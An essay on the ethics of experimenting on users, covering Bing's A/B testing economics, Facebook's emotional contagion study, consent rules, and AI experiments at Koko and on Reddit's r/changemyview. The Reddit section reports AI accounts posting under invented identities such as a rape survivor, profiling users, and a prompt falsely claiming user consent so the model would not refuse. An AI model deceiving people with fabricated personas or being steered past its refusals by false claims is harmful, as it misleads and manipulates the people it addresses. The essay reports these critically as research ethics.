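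*Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes how Bing nearly missed its most profitable idea. In 2012 an employee suggested a new way to display advertising headlines, which would take an engineer a few days to build. Managers gave it a low priority among hundreds of proposals, and nobody worked on it for more than six months. When an engineer tested it on users, it raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without hurting the main measures of users' experience.

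If a few ideas like this bring most of the gains, the company should test as many ideas as it can. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a newsletter article for marketers, calls this approach "the VC model of A/B testing". In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) worked out when the approach is right and applied their result to 1,466 tests at Bing.

In the model, a company has a fixed number of users to test on and must decide how many to give each idea. After the tests, it launches every idea it expects to be an improvement. At Bing the average idea made search very slightly worse, so the company needs a good test result before it launches anything. If ideas differ only a little in quality, a few large tests work better than small ones, which are almost useless because their results are too noisy to change what the company expects of an idea. But if a handful of ideas are enormously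 better than the rest, even a noisy test will reveal them.

The dividing line depends on how fast large effects become rare. Suppose the share of ideas with an effect bigger than δ is proportional to δ^(−α). If α is 3, effects twice as large are eight times as rare. If α is 1.15, they are only 2.2 times as rare, and statisticians call the distribution fat-tailed.

Azevedo and colleagues give a rough argument for why the line falls at α = 3. A test on n users has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ measures how much results vary from user to user. Suppose the company launches only ideas that score at least five standard errors above average. It will then catch almost every idea whose true effect is more than seven standard errors, so the value of the test is roughly

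f(n) ∝ ∫ δ × δ^(−(α+1)) dδ, from 7σ/√n to infinity, which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2)

If α is 3, the value is proportional to n, and it makes no difference whether the company runs one test or splits the same users among ten. For other values of α, it matters a great deal:

| α | Value of a test one-tenth the size | Value of ten such tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% of the large test | 3.2 times the large test |
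| 3 | 10% | The same |
| 5 | 1% | One-tenth of the large test |

The formal condition is whether the third moment, the average of the cubed size of the effect, is finite. It is finite if α is above 3, and small tests are then worth very little. If α is below 3, occasional huge effects make the average infinite, and many small tests are better than a few large ones. The rule is exact only as tests become very small.

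Bing's main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The estimated α for this measure was 1.15, far below the threshold. The average test had about 20 million users, and the model's estimate is that a test with 1 million would have captured 75% of that test's value.

The estimates for two long-run measures of how much people used Bing were about 4 and 3.8, so tests that rely on those measures should stay large. Bing's engineers considered these measures more important than the short-run ones, but they based most launch decisions on the short-run ones because changes in the long-run measures were so hard to detect. A company that switched to many small tests would find slow damage even harder to detect.

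The preliminary paper estimates that testing 20% more ideas on the same number of users would raise the gains by 18.5%, and suggests that Bing could find the extra ideas by dropping a quality check. In one part of Bing, people rated the quality of each change offline, and the roughly 20% of ideas that failed never reached a live test. The ratings seemed to predict live results poorly, so the economists inferred that the rejected ideas were probably as good as the rest.

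This evidence is weak because the 20% figure comes from a single part of Bing. Also, only the ideas that passed had live results to compare with their ratings, so the filter might be good at catching terrible ideas even if it is bad at ranking acceptable ones. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their results elsewhere, particularly to smaller and newer products.

The claims became more cautious over time. A later draft, quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, puts the benefit of trying 20% more ideas at 17.05%, assuming the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones. It also attributes 74.8% of Bing's past gains to the best 2% of ideas. In 2018 the abstract said that simple changes could "dramatically increase innovation productivity". The abstract of the published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), omits "dramatically" and gives no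 figure, but still recommends trying more ideas, possibly on fewer users each, when tails are very fat.

The case for more testing may not depend on fat tails. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fitted thin-tailed curves to three groups of tests at Netflix and concluded that the company should run far more tests if they cost nothing. Thin tails make very small tests useless, but Netflix's tests had several million users each, well above the size at which splitting them into smaller tests stops being worthwhile. Adding a substantial fixed cost per test did not reverse the conclusion. The researchers add that companies are rapidly reducing the cost of testing, but concede that the extra ideas might be worse than the current ones.

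They also recommend a lower bar for launching. Companies usually launch a change only if a result that good would arise by luck less than 5% of the time. For one group of Netflix tests, that rule maximises returns only if the company counts losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. Sudijono and colleagues regard this as unusually cautious, though it would seem less so for a product that can injure people. A company that bears a tenth of the harm it causes would have to count its own losses ten times as heavily just to account for the full harm to society.

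### If harms are rare and very large too

The Bing model leaves out effects on users during a test because the effects of a full launch are far larger, which is reasonable for search. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's Bing is experimenting on you*, a Bing manager said that the system that lets the company try new things several times a day also lets it reverse them quickly, and that only about 10% of tested features launch. A Bing blog post describes more than 250 experiments on a typical day, with regular statistical checks for any that are going badly. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*, a 2013 paper about Bing, recommends running some tests that temporarily make the service worse so the company can learn from them.

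The harms in the data are mostly small. On the main measure, the worst test lowered users' success by 0.22%, while the best raised it by 1.5%. Another short-run measure fell by 13% in its worst test. However, Azevedo and colleagues excluded tests that lasted less than a week. Bing had probably aborted some of these, so the most harmful tests may be missing.

The fitted curve is symmetrical, so very bad ideas are about as common as very good ones. In the model, the company loses nothing from the very bad ideas, because it discards them after testing. If they do damage before the company can discard them, the relationship between the damage and the number of people exposed becomes important.

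When damage grows in proportion to the number of users in a test, many small tests are no more dangerous overall than a few large ones, provided the extra ideas are no worse than the others. Testing 1,000 ideas on 1 million users each exposes as many people as testing 50 ideas on 20 million each. The small tests are safer because a single bad idea can hurt at most 1 million people instead of 20 million.

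Other damage is just as great in a small test. If an AI tool helps one attacker break into a hospital's computers, the harm is about the same whether the test had 1 million users or 20 million. The risk then depends on how many ideas the company tries, so 1,000 small tests bring 20 times as many chances of disaster as 50 large ones.

If a 1% improvement in users' success is worth something like $100 million a year, as the preliminary paper assumes, then one extra test at Bing is worth about $430,000 a year. If one extra test in 1,000 caused a disaster, the damage would have to reach about $430 million to cancel out a year's gains from all 1,000. A change to search rankings seems unlikely to do that much harm, but an AI system that can find security flaws or act on its users' behalf might.

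Past tests would also be a poor guide to the danger. If harms were distributed like Bing's gains, with 2% of ideas responsible for three-quarters of the total, a company could build up a reassuring record over dozens of tests before trying one of the most harmful ideas.

A small test may also miss a very harmful idea. The argument for small tests relies on ideas with unusually large effects on the average result. An idea that makes search much worse for most users will show up quickly, but rare injuries barely move the average.

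The filter at Bing also checked for something different from what a safety review checks for. Its raters judged the quality of search results, which the live test then measured more accurately, so the company could reasonably let the test replace the raters. Safety reviewers look for harms that a company's usual metrics may miss, and Sudijono and colleagues warn that companies which optimise short-term metrics risk harming their users. A company would need to know two things before using the Bing results to justify dropping a safety review: that its trials measure the harms that reviewers look for, and that it can stop a trial before those harms become serious.

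## Facebook's emotional contagion study and the dispute over testing on users

Bing's engineers had tested how well people could find things, and in January 2012 Facebook used the same method to test whether it could change the emotions people expressed. For one week it altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users, who did not know about the experiment. The results appeared in a scientific journal in June 2014, and for months people argued about whether a company may test on its users without asking them and whether anyone should have to approve the test first.

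### One week on the News Feed

Facebook users' friends post more than anyone can read, so ranking software picks what to show. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) had the software leave out some emotional posts. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock were at Cornell University at the time. A program counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list, which made 46.8% of posts positive and 22.4% negative.

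The team ran two experiments at the same time, one withholding positive posts and the other negative posts. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software dropped each post of the chosen kind with a probability between 10% and 90% that depended on the user's ID number. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

Seeing fewer posts might itself change what people write, so each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar number of posts at random. A user who lost 10% of positive posts should be compared with one who lost 4.68% of all posts at random.

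| Posts withheld | Positive words, as a share of all words users wrote | Negative words | Words written, compared with control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Down 0.1 percentage points | Up 0.04 points | 96.7% |
| Negative | Up 0.06 points | Down 0.07 points | 99.7% |

These effects are tiny. About 620,000 of the users posted that week, writing roughly 200 words each, so the largest change was about one fewer positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues had already argued in the paper that small effects add up on a network of Facebook's size. They estimated that even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

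The study relied on the program's word counts and included no survey of how people felt. The averages would barely have changed if the missing cheerful posts had badly affected a few dozen depressed people among the 155,000 or so in that group.

In a later post, which the psychologist Tal Yarkoni quotes in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, Kramer said Facebook wanted to check the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out. He said it was also concerned that gloomy posts might drive users away. The results were mildly reassuring about the first worry, since people who saw fewer happy posts wrote slightly less happily themselves.

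A few weeks after the outcry began, the dating site OkCupid disclosed that it had also experimented on users. It had inflated or reduced the compatibility scores it showed to some pairs of users to see how their behaviour would change, as Puschmann and Bozdag (2014) describe in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*. OkCupid was unapologetic, saying "That's how websites work," according to Her Campus, an online magazine for students.

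### Consent, Cornell and the Common Rule

According to the Facebook paper, users gave informed consent by agreeing to the company's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Informed consent normally means that people learn what a particular study involves and can refuse to take part. A reader of Yarkoni's post pointed out that in January 2012 the policy did not yet mention research. Yarkoni had not known this, but thought a broader clause about improving the service covered the test.

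Universities and hospitals run most institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that must approve research on people before it starts. Cornell's IRB decided that the project fell outside the university's programme for protecting research participants, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for its own internal purposes. On this view, the Cornell researchers were only using data that the company already had. That is harder to accept because the paper's note on contributions credits all three authors with designing the research, although Kramer alone carried it out and analysed the data.

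In July 2014 Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He did not retract the paper, and he defended the decision to publish it, given what the authors had told the journal. But he was concerned that Facebook's methods "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent with" informed consent and the chance to opt out.

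PNAS expects its authors to follow the Common Rule, the US federal regulation that says which research on people needs IRB review and consent. The regulation covers a project only if it passes two tests:

- It is research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge.
- A federal agency that has adopted the rule conducts or funds it, or the institution responsible has agreed to apply the rule more widely.

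The Common Rule, the US federal policy on human-subjects research, usually doesn't cover a company testing its own product, because the company is spending its own money and trying to improve the product rather than add to science. Facebook's experiment was unusual in that the company published it as a contribution to science. But as Verma noted, Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the rule when it collected the data.

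Neither test depends on how dangerous the experiment is. A psychologist with a federal grant may need a board's approval for a mildly upsetting questionnaire, while a company can try a much riskier feature on millions of people without any such approval. Yarkoni disliked the first test because, under it, the same experiment counts as research or not depending on what its designers intended.

Even where the Common Rule applies, researchers don't always need consent. In 2014 an IRB could waive it on four conditions:

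1. The study involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
3. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
4. Where appropriate, they give participants more information afterwards.

A revision that took effect in 2019 added a condition about identifiable personal data. "Minimal risk" means roughly the risk of everyday life. Yarkoni thought Facebook's experiment easily met that standard because the company constantly adjusts the feed. He thought many boards would have waived consent without hesitation, but that a board would almost certainly have required Facebook to tell users about the experiment afterwards.

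If he is right, an outside review board would probably have let the experiment go ahead, but it could still have changed the design without much difficulty. Besides asking Facebook to notify users, the board might have asked it to exclude children, some of whom were in the experiment, according to another of Yarkoni's readers. It might also have asked whether the company could learn enough by withholding only negative posts. Critics often demanded both consent and review, but a reviewer can protect people in experiments that would not work if everyone knew about them beforehand.

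### The case for outside oversight

The law professor James Grimmelmann argues in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* that both companies should have obtained consent and had their experiments reviewed. Academics running similar experiments at a university would typically have needed both. His most urgent worry is what he calls "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution hands enough of the work to an unregulated one to escape review. A university researcher helps design an experiment, a company runs it on its users, and the researcher then helps write up the results as a study of existing data. If review boards accept this, any researcher with a willing corporate partner can avoid them.

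Yarkoni partly agreed. He wrote that if the idea came from outside Facebook and the authors set out to avoid review, they behaved unethically, even if they kept to the letter of the rules. If Facebook planned the test for its own reasons and only later decided to publish, he saw nothing wrong. He thought it was unclear which had happened.

Grimmelmann and another law professor, Leslie Meltzer Henry, also argued that Facebook and OkCupid had broken a Maryland law that requires anyone doing research on people in the state to follow the Common Rule, whoever pays for the research. A company can avoid such a law only by showing that its test was not research. That would be difficult for Facebook, which had published its test in a scientific journal. OkCupid could argue more plausibly that it was checking whether its own matching system worked better than the power of suggestion.

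The autonomy objection does not depend on any law. Bioethics Today observed that users could not opt out of either experiment because they did not know about it, but conceded that telling them might have spoiled the results. Yarkoni's proposals would partly meet this objection. He favoured a law requiring companies to explain more clearly how they use people's data, offer an opt-out where possible and report past uses to anyone who asks. In return, academics could freely use data collected on those terms, once companies had removed identifying information.

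The law professor Ryan Calo had already proposed "consumer subject review boards" in 2013. These small committees inside companies would vet studies of consumers against principles set in advance, much as IRBs vet academic research. Such a board could review a test even if no one meant to publish it, and could look at plans that a company would never show to outsiders. Facebook later set up an internal review panel.

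The members of Calo's boards would work for the company whose plans they judged, so they might give too little weight to harms that the company does not pay for. Yarkoni wrote that large companies ran thousands of experiments like Facebook's every day, so a board would also need a quick way to decide which few to examine. A rule that exempted small changes might well have exempted Facebook's experiment, which altered only the order and selection of posts that friends had written.

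### The untested alternative

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, thinks critics compared these experiments with the wrong alternative. Companies routinely impose untested changes on all their users, and hardly anyone asks for consent to these. Meyer (2015) argues that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing version A on everyone on the basis of intuition. She uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to see risk in the test but not in the untested launch.

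Suppose, for example, that a company will launch either version A or version B for ten months and has no idea which is worse for users. If it guesses, it has an even chance of giving everyone the worse version for all ten months, so the average user can expect five months of it. If it instead gives each version to half the users for one month and then keeps the better one, the average user can expect only half a month of the worse version. During the test, each user's chance of having the worse version is no higher than if the company had guessed, and afterwards everyone gets the better one.

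Meyer also gives a real, though less clear-cut, example from education. The publisher Pearson gave students at some colleges software that displayed encouraging messages, and gave others a version without them. Many people condemned the test. The students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems, so Pearson might have made the software worse if it had trusted its instincts and encouraged everyone.

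The argument depends on what Facebook would have done without the test. It could have left the feed alone rather than withhold happy posts from everybody, and then no one would have lost posts for the experiment. Meyer's defenders can answer that the existing feed was untested too, and that it was already making people miserable if the worry about happy posts was correct. That answer justifies testing a change that might have relieved the misery, but it is less clear why it justifies deliberately making some feeds gloomier.

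The comparison with an untested launch is less apt when tests cost little. A company facing expensive tests will mostly test ideas it is already inclined to launch, and Meyer's argument is strong for those. But if tests cost almost nothing, the company can also try many ideas it would otherwise have dropped, each time exposing people to something they would never have encountered.

Meyer and Yarkoni also warned that punishing companies for published experiments would lead them to hide their other experiments. Yarkoni wrote that Facebook was one of the few companies that published any of its results, and he expected that to change. There is some evidence that it did. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, told the business school Esade that several companies had stopped working with academics on experiments after the backlash (*Why do people hate corporate experiments*). He did not name or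 count them. Companies that stop publishing may keep testing, in which case outsiders lose the chance to find mistakes in their experiments.

But the publicity also taught many users that companies were experimenting on them. Yarkoni had originally assumed that most users already knew this, and he admitted he had been wrong after reading the reactions. Continuing to use a product hardly shows that people accept a practice they do not know about.

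### Do people object to experiments, or to what is in them?

Researchers then studied objections to such experiments. In an early survey, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014) described five experiments, including one based on Facebook's, to 3,539 online workers. People who had already heard of Facebook's study responded to that scenario very differently from those who had not. News coverage may have shaped their views, or people who follow such news may simply hold different ones. Either way, the most vocal reactions in 2014 were a poor guide to what the average user thought.

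The best-known evidence for an A/B illusion comes from *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019), which reports 16 studies of 5,873 people in the United States, most of them recruited online. Each person read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist when they insert catheters. Some participants read that he prints the checklist on every doctor's badge, some that he puts up a poster in every room, and some that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which works better. The average ratings were 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment.

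The pattern recurred with blood pressure drugs, even when the scenario was set in a walk-in clinic where patients already got one drug or the other depending on which doctor was free. Healthcare workers reacted much as laypeople did. In the four studies where the researchers sorted people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made that complaint, though the patients under the policy had not been asked either.

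Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) came to the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*. In six studies, people judged either a company's policy changes or an experiment testing them. When they found every policy acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found a policy unacceptable, they disliked the experiment too, but less than the policy itself. Simonsohn's example is a company that wants its staff to exercise. People accept a test of paying staff to go to the gym but object to a test of fining them for staying away, because they object to the fine.

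The same three researchers, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, also found a statistical problem in the PNAS studies, which they explain in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019). Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts. If one dessert contains dairy and another contains peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert on its own, but 60% will object to an experiment that hands them out at random, even if none of them has anything against experiments.

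Meyer and colleagues' figures for seven non-medical and genetic-testing scenarios show how much this could matter. The fourth column below is a simple calculation of how many people would object to at least one of the two policies if their opinions of them were unrelated.

| Scenario | Object to A | Object to B | Would object to at least one | Object to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 22.9% | 21.2% |
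| Self-driving vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 32.1% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 35.6% | 21.9% |

In five of the seven, the last two columns are within three points of each other, and in the other two the experiment did better than calculated. The fourth column is somewhat too high because people who dislike one policy tend to dislike the other. Dietvorst and colleagues allowed for this by asking new participants to rate both policies. They estimated that people would give their less preferred policy an average rating of 3.44, almost the same as the 3.48 that the experiments received.

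They did not reanalyse the hospital and blood pressure scenarios, but thought both were biased against experiments. In the hospital scenario, only the director who runs an experiment appears to know about both safety measures and still denies each patient one of them. The doctor who runs an experiment in the blood pressure scenario is the only one who seems unsure how to treat his patients, and he may be conducting an unauthorised medical trial.

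Heck, Chabris and colleagues, including Meyer, then applied the critics' test in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020). They asked each of 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment, and compared each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they liked less.

| Scenario | Less preferred policy | Experiment | Accept both policies but object to the experiment |
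|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% |

The experiment lost in four of the five scenarios, including two where the critics had found no aversion. So some people do object to experiments as such, but they are a minority, and other people like experiments. In the blood pressure scenario, 59% ranked the experiment best of the three options.

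Later work shows that the result depends heavily on the scenario and how researchers describe it. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar and two colleagues (2023) reported seven studies with 5,200 people. An exact repeat of an earlier study found the aversion again, but six versions with different wording, countries or recruitment websites provided too little evidence of a general pattern. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) objected in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the team had changed too many things at once to tell which mattered, and that some of its measures did show aversion.

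Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the Covid pandemic for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below their less preferred option, while 6% to 35% rated it above their favourite. Aversion was weakest for trials of Covid drugs, Covid vaccines and school reopening. That fits one of the explanations in the 2019 study, that people dislike an experiment when they think experts should already know the answer, because few people could think that about a new disease.

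All of these studies asked about imaginary decisions. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, gave people in Germany a real one, about how to persuade 200 poor households to replace old refrigerators. They could choose a letter stressing what the household would lose by not taking part, a reminder inside the refrigerator, an experiment that assigned these two at random, or the existing letter. When a separate group judged a hypothetical version on moral grounds, 39% picked the experiment as the most appropriate option. When the choice could take effect, 72% chose it, as did 67% of a small group of policy-makers and welfare staff.

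The economists conclude that moral discomfort is a weaker barrier to experiments than the surveys suggest. But the people choosing were not the people in the experiment, and they could later earn money by predicting how well each method worked, which gave them a personal reason to want the information. A company's managers are in a similar position when they test on users. Reminders about refrigerators are also nearly harmless, so the result is weak evidence of what people would choose if the test could hurt someone.

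### Whether to randomise, and whether to release

The dispute mixed up two questions. The first is whether a company should give anyone a particular version of its product. The second is whether it should assign people to one of two versions at random when it could properly give them either.

OkCupid's false scores raise the second question. If it is wrong to tell two people that they are well matched when the company's own system rates them a poor match, doing so to every user would be worse, and having a control group does not make it right. Simonsohn makes a similar argument about Facebook, saying that users would have been at least as angry if the company had filled everyone's feed with sad stories one morning without running an experiment. Yarkoni also judges the change to the feed itself, but he disagrees with Simonsohn about it. He thinks it added no significant risk to that of using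 Facebook at all.

Meyer's defence of A/B tests mainly answers the first question, and answers it well. But Meyer assumes that both versions are fit to release, which is what a safety reviewer has to judge. The same confusion arose again when people used language models to experiment on others.

Simonsohn advises companies to test only policies they could defend outside an experiment, and to survey users when unsure. Such a survey is a cheap review before release, and it might well have stopped OkCupid's experiment. But it works only for things people can judge from a description, so an email assistant that occasionally leaks confidential details would probably pass.

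## Two disputed AI experiments on people: Koko and Reddit's r/changemyview

Facebook's experiment changed which posts people saw from their friends. A language model lets an experimenter write to thousands of people directly, at very little cost per message. Koko, a mental health charity, did this in a test it disclosed in January 2023, and a group of academics did it on Reddit's r/changemyview two years later.

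### Koko's co-written messages

Koko is a nonprofit whose users ask strangers for emotional support or volunteer to give it. In December 2022 it had about 10,000 volunteers and was helping about 1,000 people a day, according to *ChatGPT used by mental health technology application in an AI experiment* (2023). At that rate it could test a change on several thousand people within a week.

On January 6, 2023, Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described such a test in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. He wrote that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had helped with about 30,000 messages. Gizmodo reported that a volunteer could ask "Koko Bot" for a draft, then edit, send or reject it. Messages that volunteers wrote with the bot got significantly higher ratings than those they wrote alone, and response times fell by half.

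Koko ended the test anyway. According to FKKS's *Mental health startup criticized for AI use*, Morris wrote that the support "didn't work" once people learned a machine had helped, because "simulated empathy feels weird". A company that launches whatever improves its metrics would have kept the bot. But neither metric could show whether people in distress felt better a week later.

Many readers thought Morris was admitting that Koko had not told its users about the bot. Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that the company had not informed people beforehand. Morris replied that Koko explained the bot when people signed up, and that each message the bot helped to write carried the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". If so, the people who gave the higher ratings could already see that a bot was involved, which is hard to reconcile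 with the claim that the support stopped working once people knew. Perhaps many of them overlooked the label or didn't understand it.

The label gave no details of what the bot had done, and people could opt out only by not reading the message, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). Leslie Wolf, a law professor who teaches research ethics, worried about how little Koko had told users.

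Morris believed the test was exempt from informed-consent requirements. He also argued that consent was unnecessary because users had signed the standard user agreement, according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*. He may have been right about the law, since the Common Rule usually doesn't cover such tests. But the user agreement is a weak defence, as it was for Facebook.

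The ethicists' replies were mostly about the people the technology was tried on. In *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* (2023), the psychologist John Grohol argued that anyone trying such technology on vulnerable people should follow the ethics of human-subjects research, and that it was unclear whether Koko had. The medical ethicist Art Caplan said that anyone who wanted to set back the use of AI in mental health should "start exactly this way".

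Morris told Gizmodo that the row was a misunderstanding and that he shouldn't have tried to discuss the test on Twitter. After the Facebook dispute, Meyer and Yarkoni had warned that organisations would learn from public criticism not to discuss their tests publicly.

### Bots with invented lives

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to write replies and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to people.

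Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post. Another model compared the replies in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. In one version of the experiment, a further model first used the last 100 posts and comments by the person who had started the discussion to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could take these into account.

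The draft covers replies to 1,061 posts. The Decoder reported 1,783 comments in total, while the archive that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release contains 1,532.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) found that 43% of the archived comments claimed a social, professional or personal identity in the first person. They used a language model to label the comments, but found no systematic errors when they checked a sample of 100.

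The researchers said they had read every comment themselves to make sure none was harmful. If so, a member of the team read the survivor's story and approved it. They also wrote a prompt for the profiling model that falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", presumably so that the model wouldn't refuse.

### What the committee reviewed, and what changed afterwards

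Unlike Koko, the Zurich researchers had a review board, and it saw the main problems in advance. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that in April 2024 a researcher at the university presented four studies to an ethics committee, only one of which involved AI bots. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules.

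The forum bans undisclosed AI, so the researchers could not follow the last piece of advice and still run the experiment as they did. They went ahead anyway. The university told 404 Media that the committee's opinions are not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

The university also said that the lead researcher started the experiment only after leaving in September 2024, and that the researchers were therefore responsible for it. But they gave the forum's moderators a Zurich approval number and wrote in their draft that the university's committee had approved the study.

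According to *META*, the CMV Mod Team's 2025 announcement to members, the committee had authorised "values based arguments", but the researchers switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" during the experiment without consulting the committee.

Protocol amendments are meant for this situation. A protocol is the committee-approved written plan for what researchers will do and to whom. When researchers want to change it, they submit an amendment, and the committee considers whether its earlier judgement about risk and consent still holds. Under the Common Rule, they must wait for approval before making the change, unless it is needed to protect participants from an immediate hazard.

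Major changes used to be harder to make without anyone noticing. A team that wanted to tailor its arguments to each person would have had to pay people to research hundreds of strangers, and someone would probably have asked about the budget. With a language model, the team can do this by adding a few lines to a prompt.

Suppose a committee approves a prompt that asks for an argument based on the values expressed in a post, and the team then adds the poster's inferred age, ethnicity and politics. The accounts, forum and measure of success haven't changed, but the study now profiles people without their knowledge. If the team also tells the model to draw on personal experience, the model may claim to be a rape survivor. A new version of the model could start inventing such stories even with the old prompt. A tournament like the one on Reddit could also produce them, because if false testimony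 is persuasive, the judge will tend to choose replies that contain it.

A committee couldn't review every edit to a prompt, but it could approve a range of prompts in advance, much as Ng's sandbox does for product teams. It could also list the changes that require an amendment, which might include collecting new personal data, using a new kind of deception or approaching more vulnerable people. Zurich seems to have had a looser arrangement, since the researchers told the moderators about a provision for group applications "even when the specifics of each study are not fully defined".

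The experiment was easy to change, which helps explain how it went beyond what had been approved, but not why the researchers disregarded advice they had received before it began. Their draft presents the study as the first large-scale field experiment on AI persuasion, and the wish to be first may have mattered more than the ease of making changes.

### What the draft reports

The draft gives the share of replies that earned a delta:

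| Who wrote the reply | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that had the author's inferred traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI that had only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers assigned posts at random to the three AI versions but had no matching group of human writers. They compared the AI with whoever replied on the forum, including people who made little effort. They also excluded deleted posts, which left 478 of the original 1,061.

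If the three groups were about the same size and none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI's overall success rate would be about 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. According to the draft, the results also held up after allowing for how quickly the AI replied. The AI therefore probably did better than the average commenter, though how much better is uncertain.

Profiling people made little or no difference. Chance alone could easily produce the gap between the first two rows, and the AI trained on successful comments did worse than the one given only the post. The researchers had departed from the approved plan to use methods that brought no clear gain.

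### How the moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university. They wanted an apology and asked the university to advise against publication. On April 26, they told the forum's members about the experiment.

The committee replied that it had investigated, that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, and that it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. But the university called the risks minimal and considered the findings too important to suppress. The draft offers little support for calling the risks minimal. It counts deltas and "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, and neither would show whether a reader was upset.

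Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish, and withdrew public access to the draft. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a copy.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that forum members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people. That loss of trust would affect everyone who uses the forum, including those who never encountered a bot. Even if each person who received an AI reply had consented, nobody would have asked the other members, which is a good reason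 to consult moderators as well as individuals.

### Whether persuasion research has to be covert

The researchers argued that they had to study covert persuasion where it would happen. Earlier experiments mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, and people may be harder or easier to persuade in ordinary life. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Digital Moneybox's *Zurich Uni’s secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors’ opinions* reports that they also said malicious actors could already use the same methods on a large scale.

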